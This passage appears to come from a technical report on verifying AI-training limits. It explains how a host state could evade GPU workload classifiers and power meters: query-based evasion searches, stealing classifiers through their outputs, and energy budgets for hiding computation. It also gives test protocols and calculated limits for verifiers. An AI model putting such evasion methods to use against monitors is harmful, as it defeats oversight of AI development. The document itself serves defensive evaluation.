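Much of the theory comes from research on spam filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, pointed out that an attacker can beat a filter without reconstructing it, by finding an input that the filter passes and that still serves the attacker's purpose nearly as well. A spammer wants a message close to the best sales pitch, and an evader would want a workload that loses little training speed or needs little extra computing.

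Lowd and Meek describe each input by n features and assume that the attacker knows what they are. The attacker has an ideal input, x*, and prices every other input by its distance from x*:

cost = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

Each a is the price of changing one feature by one unit. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and then proceeds in four steps:

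1. It changes the flagged input one feature at a time until it matches the other. The verdict must flip along the way, after at most n queries.
2. It narrows in on the point where the verdict flips by repeatedly halving the interval.
3. From there, it measures how far each of the other features must move to flip the verdict, which gives the features' relative weights.
4. It picks the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and changes only that feature of x* until the classifier passes it.

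The number of queries is polynomial, so it grows like a fixed power of the number of features instead of doubling with each one added. The attacker can get as close to the lowest possible cost as they like. If every feature is yes-or-no and all changes cost the same, Lowd and Meek guarantee only a cost of at most twice the minimum.

This efficiency depends on the classifier being linear. Lowd and Meek also describe a classifier that passes just two inputs, one of which suits the attacker better than the other. An attacker who already has the worse input can find the better one only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

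### Query counts for convex classifiers

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, 2010) extended the result to classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the passed inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and detectors that flag anything outside a sphere around normal behaviour. Learning the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries, but Nelson and colleagues showed that it often takes far fewer to find an input that passes and differs little from the one the attacker wants to use.

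Suppose the flagged set is convex. The attacker picks a cost and spends all of it on one feature at a time, once upwards and once downwards, which gives 2n inputs to try. If the classifier flags them all, convexity guarantees that it flags everything cheaper too. If it passes one, the attacker has an evasion at that cost. Either way, the attacker has narrowed the range and can try a cost in between. The number of rounds is

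L = log₂(log₂ G ÷ log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up

Here G is the cost of the lowest-cost known evasion divided by a cost below which the classifier flags everything, and ε is how far above the minimum cost the attacker will go. With G = 16 and ε = 0.1, L is 5. The invented classifier from the first section has 20 features, so the search would take at most 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 queries, or about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. For the 166 features that Rahman and Tajdari used, the limit would be 1,660 queries.

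The count rises steeply if the permitted set is the convex one, or if the attacker measures cost as straight-line distance:

| Convex set | Measure of cost | Queries for n features | With n = 20, G = 16 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged inputs | Sum of the price of each change | At most 2nL | 200 |
| Permitted inputs | Sum of the price of each change | On the order of n⁵ | About 3 million, ignoring constants and logarithms |
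| Flagged inputs | Straight-line distance | At least [(1 + ε)² ÷ ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((n − 2)/2) in the worst case | About 7 million |

All these query counts assume a fixed classifier that gives the same answer every time, and an attacker who can submit any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues say that real attackers face noisy answers, partly unknown features and the need to submit genuine objects. An evader faces all three. It has to run a real program on a real chip while still training the model, and one change to the program alters many features at once. A search that takes 200 queries in theory could take far more in practice, or fail.

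Private testing removes one obstacle, because a host state testing in its own building does not need to hide its queries. Nelson and colleagues expect that many real attackers will need to, and they admit that their searches would expose an attacker because the queries start from the input the attacker wants to use.

### Copying a model from its outputs

An attacker can also use queries to build a copy and study it at leisure. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this for several kinds of model in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. The easiest was logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. With n input features, it has n + 1 unknown numbers. Each probability it returns gives one equation, so n + 1 queries are enough to find them all. The attacks took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input.

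Decision trees took more work because their scores change in jumps. A tree sends each input down a series of branches to an end point, or leaf, and all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score. Tramèr and colleagues used the exact score to recognise the leaf. They varied one feature until the score changed, which revealed a rule the tree used to branch, and repeated this from every new leaf. Copying eight public trees, with 26 to 318 leaves each, took between 1,722 and 101,057 queries per tree. The copies agreed with the originals on 87–100% of test inputs. Leaving some features blank made copying faster for most trees, but an evader couldn't leave features blank because a sensor measures whatever the workload produces.

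None of these results covers the random forests used on GPU signals. Rahman and Tajdari's forest averages the outputs of 400 trees, so a score no longer identifies a single leaf. Tramèr and colleagues did not test forests, but they suspected that an attacker would get only a rough copy of one and that evasion might still work. The theorem for linear classifiers doesn't apply either. A logistic regression that Rahman and Tajdari fitted to their 166 features was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the forest, so a linear rule misses much of what the forest uses. A forest's flagged and permitted sets need not be convex. The same is true of the isolation forest, another collection of trees, that Kimpson fitted to declared work.

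The lack of a theorem doesn't make forests safe. One of Rahman and Tajdari's white-box disguises ran a copy of the classifier and adjusted the workload in response to its score. This disguise needed the score but not the parameters, so an evader could try it with any sealed unit that displays a live score. Query access may be as good as white-box access for disguises of this kind.

### Why hiding the code is not enough

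Software engineers sometimes protect a program by obfuscation, which rewrites the code so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) defined obfuscation as perfect if someone who holds the rewritten program can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it on inputs of their choice. They proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses specially built programs containing a secret that nobody can find through queries, although anyone who has the code, in any version, can extract it.

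Those programs are artificial, and the proof doesn't rule out hiding a particular classifier. The definition is more useful to an evaluator because it shows the most that hiding code could achieve. The holder of a perfectly obfuscated classifier could still query it. If 41 scores are enough to copy a logistic regression, the holder could copy a perfectly obfuscated one with 41 queries. A perfect seal has the same limit. Both can reduce white-box access to query access, so their value depends on how well the classifier resists an evader who can query it freely.

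### What 200 private attempts are worth

In the earlier example of twenty disguises, private testing gave the evader a 64% chance of finding one that worked. More attempts can make up for a much lower chance of success on each. If each new disguise has a 2% chance of passing, a single live attempt succeeds 2% of the time, but 200 independent attempts on an identical unit have a 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, chance of finding a disguise that works. With 35 attempts, the chance is already slightly above 50%.

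Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a team tends to produce variations on a few ideas. If the 200 disguises came from only ten ideas, and all variations on an idea passed or failed together, the chance that at least one works would fall to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. The classifier might also have no weakness to find. The third column of the table assumes a 50% chance that no disguise works and a 50% chance that each disguise works 4% of the time. A single attempt still has a 2% chance of success, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds cannot exceed 50%, however many the team makes.

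A disguise that passes in private may still fail on the deployed unit, perhaps because the verifier has refitted the classifier or the evader practised on an imperfect substitute. The last column assumes that half of the disguises that pass in private also pass live, and that the evader gets only one live attempt.

| Private attempts | Independent, 2% each | 50% chance that nothing works, otherwise 4% each | Independent, 2% each, and half of those that pass also pass live |
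|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 32% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 49% |

Even under the less favourable assumptions, an evader with 200 private attempts is far better off than one who has to try live. The advantage may also be larger than the table shows, because the figures assume that the evader learns nothing from failed attempts. An evader who does learn should have a better than 2% chance of success on later attempts.

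Noise can make private testing look more successful than it is. If the classifier misses every disguise 2% of the time at random, about four of the 200 attempts will pass by luck, but the deployed unit will still catch each of those disguises 98% of the time. If it instead misses the same 2% of disguises every time, a search will find ones that keep working. Rerunning the disguises that passed shows whether the misses were random or repeatable. In the simulated facility that Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied, some disguised runs stayed hard to detect all day, so at least some misses are probably repeatable.

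### Why query limits fail in private

An online service can charge for queries, cap the number per customer or block customers whose queries look like an attack. These defences work only if the service can see the queries, and even then charging gives little protection. Tramèr and colleagues spent between 3 and 15 cents per model to copy models they had set up on Amazon's prediction service.

The verifier does not see the queries that a host state makes in its own building. The unit could count its verdicts for inspectors to read on their next visit, or it could shut down after a set number. However, the limit must allow normal use. A unit that gives a verdict every ten seconds gives 8,640 a day, so a cap that allows continuous monitoring also allows a search of 200 or 1,660 queries. A log of the workloads' signals would be more useful than a count, because inspectors could look for a long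 series of similar workloads with small changes.

A counter or log also covers only the unit it is in. The evader can avoid both by extracting the program and running a copy without them, or by building a substitute. An evaluator should therefore credit a query limit only where the verifier can show that the host state has no other way to get answers.

### Scores, verdicts, delays and silence

The number of queries needed to copy a classifier depends heavily on what the unit shows. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy the same logistic regressions from yes-or-no verdicts alone, 50 times as many as with scores. A copy that agreed with the original on 99% of test inputs took 827 queries. They did not try to copy decision trees from verdicts alone, and expected the verdict-only methods they used on other models to work poorly on trees.

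Rounding the score is a weaker defense against copying. For models related to logistic regression, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on copying. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from verdicts. Rounding to three or four places badly hampered the copying of most of the classification trees. The effect on forests is unknown. Rounding is unnecessary if the unit shows only "flag" or "no flag", and inspectors can get the exact score from an encrypted record.

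Delaying the verdict slows an evader who needs each answer before choosing the next query. The method for copying trees works this way, so a month's delay after every query would make it impractical. With other methods, the evader can send many queries at once, and copying a logistic regression from its scores takes a single batch. In the search by Nelson and colleagues, the evader can send all 2n inputs for one cost level together, so the example with 200 queries needs only five rounds. If verdicts arrive monthly, that takes five months, and a patient host state could wait that long.

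Delaying the verdict slows the inspected state's tests, but they remain private if a hosted unit calculates the verdict and stores it for later display. If the verifier instead calculates it abroad from the raw signal, the verifier sees every attempt, including the failures.

If a unit doesn't display its verdict or leak it in some other way, the evader has to test against a substitute. A unit that sends an encrypted message only when it raises an alarm reveals the verdict even if nobody breaks the encryption, so it should send messages of the same size on a fixed schedule. Inspectors who arrive within days of every flagged workload also leak the verdict. This gives the host state a slow form of query access, although each query risks exposure.

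### Copies made without seeing a verdict

A host state that never sees the deployed classifier's verdicts can still train its own classifier on published recordings or on new ones it makes. This substitute helps the state only if disguises that get past it also get past the deployed classifier. The closest evidence comes from Kimpson, who compared several classifiers on the same disguised training runs.

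Kimpson fitted one random forest, the on-site classifier, to recordings from the monitored GPU. He fitted a second, the replica, to 300 separate recordings that followed the design published by Gargiulo and Kulp. Both sets of recordings came from the same GPU and probe, and the replica did well on recordings like those it was fitted to. Kimpson then tested both classifiers on a run in which training shared the GPU with declared inference. The on-site classifier flagged every window, while the replica flagged only 0.6%.

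An evader who had practised on the replica would have thought this disguise almost perfect, but the on-site classifier would have caught it immediately, probably because the replica used different recordings. A version of the on-site classifier fitted without any examples of disguised training also flagged every window, so those examples can't explain the gap. Part of it may come from the on-site classifier's unusual threshold. Almost all declared work scored exactly zero, which put the threshold at zero. Once the classifier had identified a window as AI work, a single vote for training among its 500 trees was enough to flag it, so an evader needs to copy the threshold as well as the forest.

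Substitutes also give conflicting results. Kimpson fitted two more forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, one with their disguised training and one without. At the same threshold of 0.5, the forest fitted with the disguised training flagged every window of the shared run, and the other flagged none. An evader who had built only the forest fitted without it would have been badly misled, but building both would have shown them not to trust the disguise.

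The timing of recordings can also make a copy worse. When Kimpson fitted a small detector to a few minutes of declared inference, it flagged 11% of the rest of the same run but 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A copy based on one afternoon's recordings could have the same problem, though a host state has time to record over many days.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers, however, were more than 99% accurate on unfamiliar GPU models, which seems to show that classifiers can transfer between models. Even those fitted on a single data-centre GPU model were right more than 90% of the time on other data-centre models. Classifiers that use current probes may not transfer this way, since Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only one H200 and have not established that their classifier works on other devices.

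But Rahman and Tajdari measured this transfer on undisguised work, where two good classifiers agree because both are right. An evader needs the substitute to agree with the deployed classifier on disguised work. If ten of 1,000 windows contain disguised training, the two classifiers could disagree on all ten and still agree on 99% of the windows.

Kimpson's comparison is also limited, because it covers one run of a small model and nobody designed the disguise to fool the replica. A serious evader might build several substitutes and accept only a disguise that scores well below the threshold on all of them. Tramèr and colleagues describe research on neural networks in which inputs made using a substitute often fooled both the substitute and its target, even though the two agreed only about 80% of the time. No published study seems to have designed disguises against a substitute for a workload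 classifier and then tested them on the original. Until one does, an evaluator can't assume that copies are useless to an evader or that they are as good as the original.

### A protocol for testing query access

The test starts from a frozen classifier, as the full-knowledge test does, but the team gets only the access the host state would have.

1. **Knowledge.** Write down what the team knows about the signals, features and method, and give it nothing else.
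2. **Output.** Choose what the team sees after each attempt: a score, a rounded score, a verdict, a delayed verdict or nothing. If the design is undecided, repeat the test for each option with a new team.
3. **Budget.** Estimate how many answers the host state could get between inspections. One unit with ten-second windows gives about 259,000 verdicts in 30 days. If the alarm rule needs a full day of readings, the same unit gives 30.
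4. **Substitute.** State whether the team may build one, and from which recordings. Run the test both ways and count attempts on the substitute separately.
5. **Checkpoints.** After 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, have the team hand over the disguise it would use. Make new recordings of it, score them on a unit the team has never touched, and keep the results from the team until the end. Otherwise each checkpoint becomes an extra query.
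6. **Curve.** Plot the detection rate against the number of attempts, with the white-box result as a horizontal line for comparison.

The table shows invented results for a classifier with a white-box detection rate of 6%. In the last column, the attempts are on the substitute.

| Attempts | Score shown | Verdict only | Nothing shown, substitute allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
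| 10 | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 100 | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 70% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 35% | 74% |

When the evader can see the classifier's score, the detection rate falls almost to the white-box level, so keeping the parameters secret would help the verifier little against a patient evader. When the evader sees only verdicts, the rate is still falling at 10,000 attempts, and the evaluator can't say where it would stop. The substitute stops helping after about 1,000 attempts, probably because it differs from the real classifier. A better substitute could lower the detection rate further, so the evaluator should report how the team built it.

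The evaluator should also report what share of the disguises that passed on the substitute still passed on the deployed unit. If 12 of 30 did, the estimated share is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25–58%. Kimpson's comparison amounts to a single disguise that nobody had designed to fool the replica, which is far too little data to estimate this share.

The budget matters most when the team finds no working disguise. Suppose each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing one. A team that makes 200 attempts has an 82% chance of finding none, while a host state that makes 2,000 has an 86% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator should therefore give detection rates only for budgets up to the number of attempts the team made.

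## Calculating limits that hold whatever the state knows

An adversarial test shows how much one team managed to hide, and a better team might hide more. An evaluator can also calculate the largest amount of hidden work that the measurements cannot rule out. The calculation assumes that the operator sets everything it controls, such as the chip's speed and the numbers it processes, to hide as much as possible. Learning the method does not help the host state, because the calculation already assumes that the state knows everything. But the limit is only as good as the physical measurements behind it, and it may be too loose to be useful.

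### The energy argument and its weak points

Rahman and Tajdari make an argument of this kind but don't calculate a limit. They point out that the backward pass roughly triples the energy used per token, and suggest that features based on energy may become more important as classifiers harden, because evaders may learn to defeat other features. The LessWrong post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* goes further, arguing that if both sides can inspect a detector, its strength has to come from the physics of the hardware because it can't come from secrecy.

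An operator can get around the argument by training slowly, and the LessWrong post concedes that a state preparing for catastrophic misuse "can pay and they can wait". According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), pre-training the 32-billion-parameter language model Olmo 3 32B took about 1.05 million GPU-hours and an estimated 1,423 megawatt-hours of data-centre energy. The GPU-hours are equivalent to about 120 GPUs running for a year. In a busy facility with 10,000 similar GPUs, a hidden run of this size spread over a year would use about 1.2% of the facility's energy. To notice it from energy alone, the verifier would have to know the declared work's expected energy use to within about 1%.

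Nobody can predict the energy of honest inference that closely from a token count. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations and found that processing more requests together could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. The same model on the same type of chip used 0.151 joules per token for ordinary conversation and 0.312 for problem solving, each at its largest batch size. Energy per token also depends on the length of the replies. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that every request has a fixed energy cost, so a longer reply can use less energy per token while using more in total. This ordinary variation could hide training's factor of three.

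The energy of a single operation isn't fixed either. An operator can reduce it by lowering a chip's clock speed, which also lets it run at a lower voltage. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), from Nvidia, reports using this method to cut the energy per training token by up to 28.2% while training only 0.36% more slowly. Much of that saving came from chips that were waiting for others. However, *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) reports a 14.6% saving for a 0.6% slowdown even on a single consumer GPU, by choosing a separate clock speed for each type of calculation. Honest operators have good reason to save energy in these ways, so a verifier could not treat unusually low energy use as suspicious.

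Measuring running time cannot replace measuring energy. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that training and inference runs of almost equal length on A100 chips differed by up to a factor of 6.6 in energy per GPU.

Training may not need a backward pass. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes pre-training a small language model without one, by testing a large population of altered versions of the model. The method worked much worse with a population of two, so it replaces the backward pass with many forward passes. It has not produced anything like an advanced model, but it shows that the factor of three comes from the usual way of training and is not a physical limit.

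A weaker version of the argument still holds. Every operation uses some energy, whatever its purpose, so a reading of total energy puts an upper limit on how many operations a chip can have carried out. The limit is tighter when the energy per operation varies less.

### From an energy reading to a limit

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), who simulated a facility meter, calculate a limit that holds whatever the state knows. It applies to an operator that declares some work and secretly runs more on the same machine. The verifier has a power meter outside the chip, and assumes only that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran.

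The calculation depends partly on the number format, which is how the chip stores numbers. The fp16 format uses 16 bits per number and int8 uses 8, so a chip can usually do int8 arithmetic faster and with less energy.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Length of the observation window, in seconds |
| F | The machine's peak speed in the declared format, in operations per second |
| h | Declared work, as a share of the F × T operations the machine could do in the window |
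| r_high, r_low | The highest and lowest energy that one declared operation could cost |
| r_hidden | The lowest energy that one extra, hidden operation could cost |
| ΔP | The gap between the highest and lowest overhead power, meaning power not spent on the operations themselves |
| γ | The machine's peak speed in the hidden work's format, divided by F |
| β | The most work the operator could hide, as a multiple of F × T |

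The first step is an energy budget. The verifier can object only if the total energy is higher than any honest run could have used, which means declared work at r_high plus the highest overhead. The operator therefore runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low, and has the difference to spend:

spare energy = (r_high − r_low) × h × F × T + ΔP × T

Dividing by the cost of a hidden operation gives the number of operations this energy could pay for. Dividing again by F × T expresses it as a multiple of the machine's declared capacity:

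β from energy = [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP ÷ F] ÷ r_hidden

The hidden work also has to fit on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the window, which leaves 1 − h for everything else:

β from capacity = γ × (1 − h)

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. More declared work provides more spare energy but leaves less time to use it. The operator decides how much work to declare and can hide the most work at the value of h where the two limits are equal, so the verifier has to quote the limit at that point.

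### Working the example for one A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU. To find the range for declared work, they ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 ways, varying the number format, the values being multiplied and where the chip stored them. In the fp16 format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of that range came from the values, because a circuit uses more energy when more of its bits change. If the verifier could not check the format, the range would be 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules.

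The overhead estimate comes from measuring the chip's power draw in several idle states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% meter error widened the gap to 41.2 watts.

To estimate the energy used by each hidden operation, Kimpson and colleagues added increasing amounts of hidden work to a fixed ten-second window and measured how much the total energy rose. Each extra int8 operation added 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower confidence bound, 0.51, to calculate the limit. Dividing a run's total energy by its operations would have included power that the chip draws anyway, which would have overstated the energy per hidden operation and made the limit too low.

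Nvidia gives the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8, so γ is 2. In ten seconds the machine could do 3.12 quadrillion fp16 operations. Suppose the operator declares 42% of that, or 1.31 quadrillion:

- The uncertain cost of declared work frees 1.31 quadrillion × 1.09 picojoules, or about 1,428 joules.
- The overhead frees 41.2 watts × 10 seconds, or 412 joules.
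- At 0.51 picojoules each, these 1,840 joules pay for about 3.61 quadrillion hidden operations.
- The declared work leaves 5.8 seconds free, enough for about 3.62 quadrillion int8 operations.

The two limits are almost equal, and dividing either by 3.12 quadrillion gives a β of about 1.16. β can exceed one because it is measured against the machine's fp16 capacity, while the hidden work runs in int8 at twice the speed. The machine spends 58% of the window on hidden work, which amounts to 116% of what it could do in fp16 over the whole window.

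A power meter is a weak check if it cannot rule out a number of hidden operations greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. The meter is accurate and the declaration is true, but the check is still much less reassuring than the energy argument implies.

### What an actual schedule managed to hide

The calculation assumes that declared work, overhead and hidden work can all use their minimum energy at the same time, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much of the limit an operator could use by running pairs of schedules with the same declared work on another A100. In each pair, the honest schedule used more energy than necessary for the declared work, while the other used less and spent the difference on hidden int8 operations. A schedule passed if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations.

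The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 times the machine's declared capacity, with 21.6% of capacity declared. The calculated limit for that much declared work is 0.72. If the measured ranges are right, the true maximum across all levels of declared work is between 0.41 and 1.16. Part of the gap between the tested and calculated values exists because real programs run slower than the published peak speeds. Using the speeds Kimpson and colleagues achieved would lower the upper limit to 0.91, but they don't rely on that figure because an operator might write faster programs.

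The 0.41 should also be read with caution because it measures operations, not progress in training. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, about the same as multiplying zeros, which computes nothing. Kimpson and colleagues later measured at least 2.54 picojoules per operation in an int8 layer of a real language model processing text. If each hidden operation needed that much, the same spare energy would support about 0.09 of the machine's capacity. An evaluator would learn much more from a demonstration in which the hidden training was useful.

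### The access behind each lower figure

The limit falls if the verifier learns more or assumes more. The table lists the steps in order, and each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column multiplies the limit by 10,000 chips to show how quickly a large facility could hide 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's cap on a training run.

| What the verifier adds | Access or assumption | β | Time for 10,000 A100s to hide 10²⁴ operations |
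|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the declared work ran in fp16 | Access | 1.16 | 3 days |
| Observes the clock speed and where the chip keeps its data | Access | Not calculated | – |
| Reruns the declared work on its own hardware | Access | 0.34 | 11 days |
| Takes hidden work to cost at least as much per operation as the measured language-model layers | Assumption | 0.071 | 52 days |
| Takes the chip's overhead to be that of a working chip, not a cold one | Assumption | 0.059 | 63 days |

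By rerunning the declared work, the verifier can measure how much energy it uses instead of allowing for the whole range of possible values. The verifier needs the actual data the operator processed, which many host states would be reluctant to hand over. Its hardware also won't match the operator's exactly. The limit of 0.34 allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, an assumption based on A100s that agreed to within 2–3%. With a difference of 0.2, which might arise between chips from different makers, the limit would be about 0.54.

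The rows below the second row depend on it, though it has no figure. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the operator can run the declared work at a different speed from the rerun, so the limit stays near 1 and rerunning the work gains the verifier almost nothing. The chip might sign reports of its clock speed, the facility might lock the speed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it. According to Kimpson and colleagues, nobody can deploy any of these methods today.

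In the last two steps, the verifier assumes something about what the operator is hiding or how the chip behaves, rather than gaining new information. The final assumption is fairly safe, since a chip that is working throughout the window cannot also be cold. The one before it lowers the limit most and is harder to defend. Kimpson and colleagues measured two configurations of one model's layer, and they say the result isn't a minimum for all useful computation. A host state that found a more efficient way to do useful work could exceed 0.071 without breaking any physical law. An evaluator should therefore describe 0.34 as the limit on what the operator can do under the stated access, and 0.059 as a limit on one kind of hidden work.

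Kimpson and colleagues also consider an operator who hides only fp16 work, on the grounds that training an advanced model in int8 is impractical. This lowers the first limit from 1.16 to 0.66, and the limit with rerunning from 0.34 to 0.23. The small model in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* had all its weights in int8, so a verifier relying on this assumption would have to review it regularly.

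If the limit of 0.059 applied to every chip in the facility, 10,000 A100s could still hide 10²⁴ operations in about two months. An evaluator should always convert a share of capacity into the treaty's own units, because the same share can hide far more computation in a large facility than in a small one. About 70% of the 0.059 limit comes from uncertainty about overhead. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a trusted on-site reading of the overhead would lower the limit to 0.030.

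### What the limit leaves out

The limit covers all computation, whether training or inference. It is based only on total energy and ignores the pattern of energy use over time, which classifiers depend on. It also counts every operation the chip executes, including wasted ones. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 answering only a few requests at once can execute up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needs. The number of hidden operations is therefore an upper limit on hidden training, and the times in the table are the shortest possible.

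The assumption about the declaration matters most when the operator lies about the kind of work. If the operator declares inference but trains a model instead, the energy used may match what the verifier expects, and none of the work counts as hidden in the calculation. The verifier needs another way to confirm that the declared work ran.

Random checks can provide a limit for this as well. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes that the operator should commit to records of its work before the verifier chooses which ones to check. If n randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that the share of false records is below p, where

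(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 checks, p is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%, however many records there are. This holds even if the host state knows the whole procedure, except which records the verifier will draw. It also requires that every check of a false record exposes it. The calculation doesn't cover work for which no record exists, but the power limit does.

Kimpson and colleagues measured one GPU at a time, all of the same model. They give no formula for a whole facility, because the operator could spread declared work across chips in many ways, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide. They also read energy from the chip's own counter. A treaty would need an outside meter, which would also measure cooling and power-conversion losses, making the overhead less certain. Whether the verifier can trust that meter depends on who holds it.

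The most serious gap is the clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues could not control. The chip stayed within 3% of one speed while they measured the energy use of declared work, but a real operator could choose other speeds. They estimate that doing so could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If a different speed raised the top of the declared range from 2.19 to 3.29 picojoules and changed nothing else, β would rise from 1.16 to about 1.45. So 1.16 is a worst case only for the clock speeds they measured.

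### When to calculate and when to test

A calculated limit can replace an adversarial test when the treaty restricts the total amount of computation and the limit is below what the verifier can tolerate. If a verifier could accept hidden work of up to 10% of capacity, and every condition behind the 0.059 limit held, testers would learn little from further attempts to hide work from the meter. They would do better to try to disprove the measurements behind the limit, for instance by looking for useful work that needs less than 2.53 picojoules per operation, the figure used to calculate the last two rows of the table.

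When the limit is above what the verifier can tolerate, the calculation shows that the measurements can't exclude a violation, but not that anyone could carry one out. The evaluator then also needs a test, and should report both results, as Kimpson and colleagues did with 0.41 and 1.16. If the team in the test hides more useful training than the verifier can accept, the meter has failed, and a tighter calculation won't change that. If the team hides less, the evaluator can narrow the gap between the two results by letting the team continue or by measuring the ranges more closely.

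A classifier still needs the full-knowledge test, because its task is to tell which kind of work ran. No published study appears to have calculated how well a disguise could do against a classifier at best. The energy limit can make the full-knowledge test more efficient. If the verifier has shown that undeclared work cannot exceed 6% of capacity, the test team can ignore disguises that need more and spend its time on training that fits within the 6% or passes as declared work.

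## Choosing which secrets to keep and where the classifier runs

The verifier can rely on two kinds of secret. Stored secrets are the features, fitted parameters and threshold that make up the classifier's design. Fresh secrets, such as the time of a measurement or a random choice of chips or tests, don't exist until the verifier needs them. A host state that knows every parameter of the classifier may still not know which chips the verifier will measure next week, because the verifier has not chosen them yet.

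### What a leak costs the verifier

Once the host state extracts a stored secret from one unit, it knows that secret for every unit that shares it. The verifier can refit the classifier, but the new version has to recognise the same training from the same signals, so it will probably resemble the old one, and some old disguises will still work. If the verifier instead relies on secret choices that it makes independently each time, such as when to take measurements, learning last month's times doesn't help the host state predict next month's.

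A signing key falls between the two. The device creates the key at random but has to store it for as long as it uses the key to sign readings. A host state that copies the key can forge readings until the verifier replaces it, but the old key doesn't help the state forge readings signed with the new one.

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, cites Kerckhoffs' nineteenth-century doctrine that a system's security must depend on its key and not on the secrecy of its design. A workload classifier can't follow this rule completely. Its parameters describe what training looks like, and the host state can work out much of that from its own recordings, so the parameters don't work as a key.

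In *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) expect an inspected state to demand a detailed understanding of the monitoring hardware, and perhaps the source code. They also distrust seals, because their team studied hundreds of kinds and found a quick, low-tech way to defeat each one. They therefore designed a scheme that loses little if someone breaks in.

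Their device stores a long series of random tables, each of which swaps the digits 0 to 9 for one another. It encrypts each digit of a reading with a new table and then erases that table. Suppose a digit was 4 and the table turned it into 7. An intruder who knows both numbers still has only a 1 in 9 chance of guessing what a 5 would have become. The chance of faking six such digits is 1 in 531,441.

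Even an unnoticed break-in therefore leaves earlier readings safe. Later readings are more exposed because the unused tables are still in the device. To protect them, the device has to notice the intrusion and erase the two-byte number that determines which table comes next. Johnston and colleagues say this erasure takes about two microseconds. A classifier's parameters can't have this protection, since the unit needs the same ones for every reading.

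### Seismic stations in a host country

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a similar problem for a ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring country would place seismometers in the host country to detect underground explosions. It feared that the host would hide an explosion by substituting a false record. The host feared that the device would send out other intelligence along with the seismic data. Ordinary encryption would make the data harder to forge, but it would also prevent the host from reading what the device sent.

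Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, reviews a solution called message authentication without secrecy. It uses a pair of keys, one that only encrypts and one that only decrypts. In his example, a reading takes up 48 bits:

1. The device adds 16 zeros to the reading, making a 64-bit message.
2. It encrypts the whole message with a secret key that the host does not have.
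3. The host decrypts the result with the other key. It checks that the message contains the reading it expected and nothing else, then passes on the encrypted version.
4. The monitor decrypts it with the same key as the host and accepts the reading only if the 16 zeros are there.

Of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages, only 2⁴⁸ decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a made-up message has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Altering a genuine message doesn't help, because every part of the encrypted version depends on every part of the original. But the host can test guesses with its own decryption key, and a computer can make 65,536 guesses in under a second, so a working system needs far more than 16 zeros.

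If the cipher used the same key to encrypt and decrypt, anyone who could decrypt messages could also forge them. The host would therefore have to wait until after each exchange to receive the key, and would have to trust the device until then.

According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, engineers put the seismometers in a steel tube and buried it in a concrete-filled borehole, so that the instruments would probably detect any tampering. The package generated its keys only after both sides had sealed it, because otherwise one side could disown a message by claiming that a defector had leaked the key. Either side might also suspect the other of building hidden functions into the equipment, so designers proposed that one side make several devices and the other take some apart.

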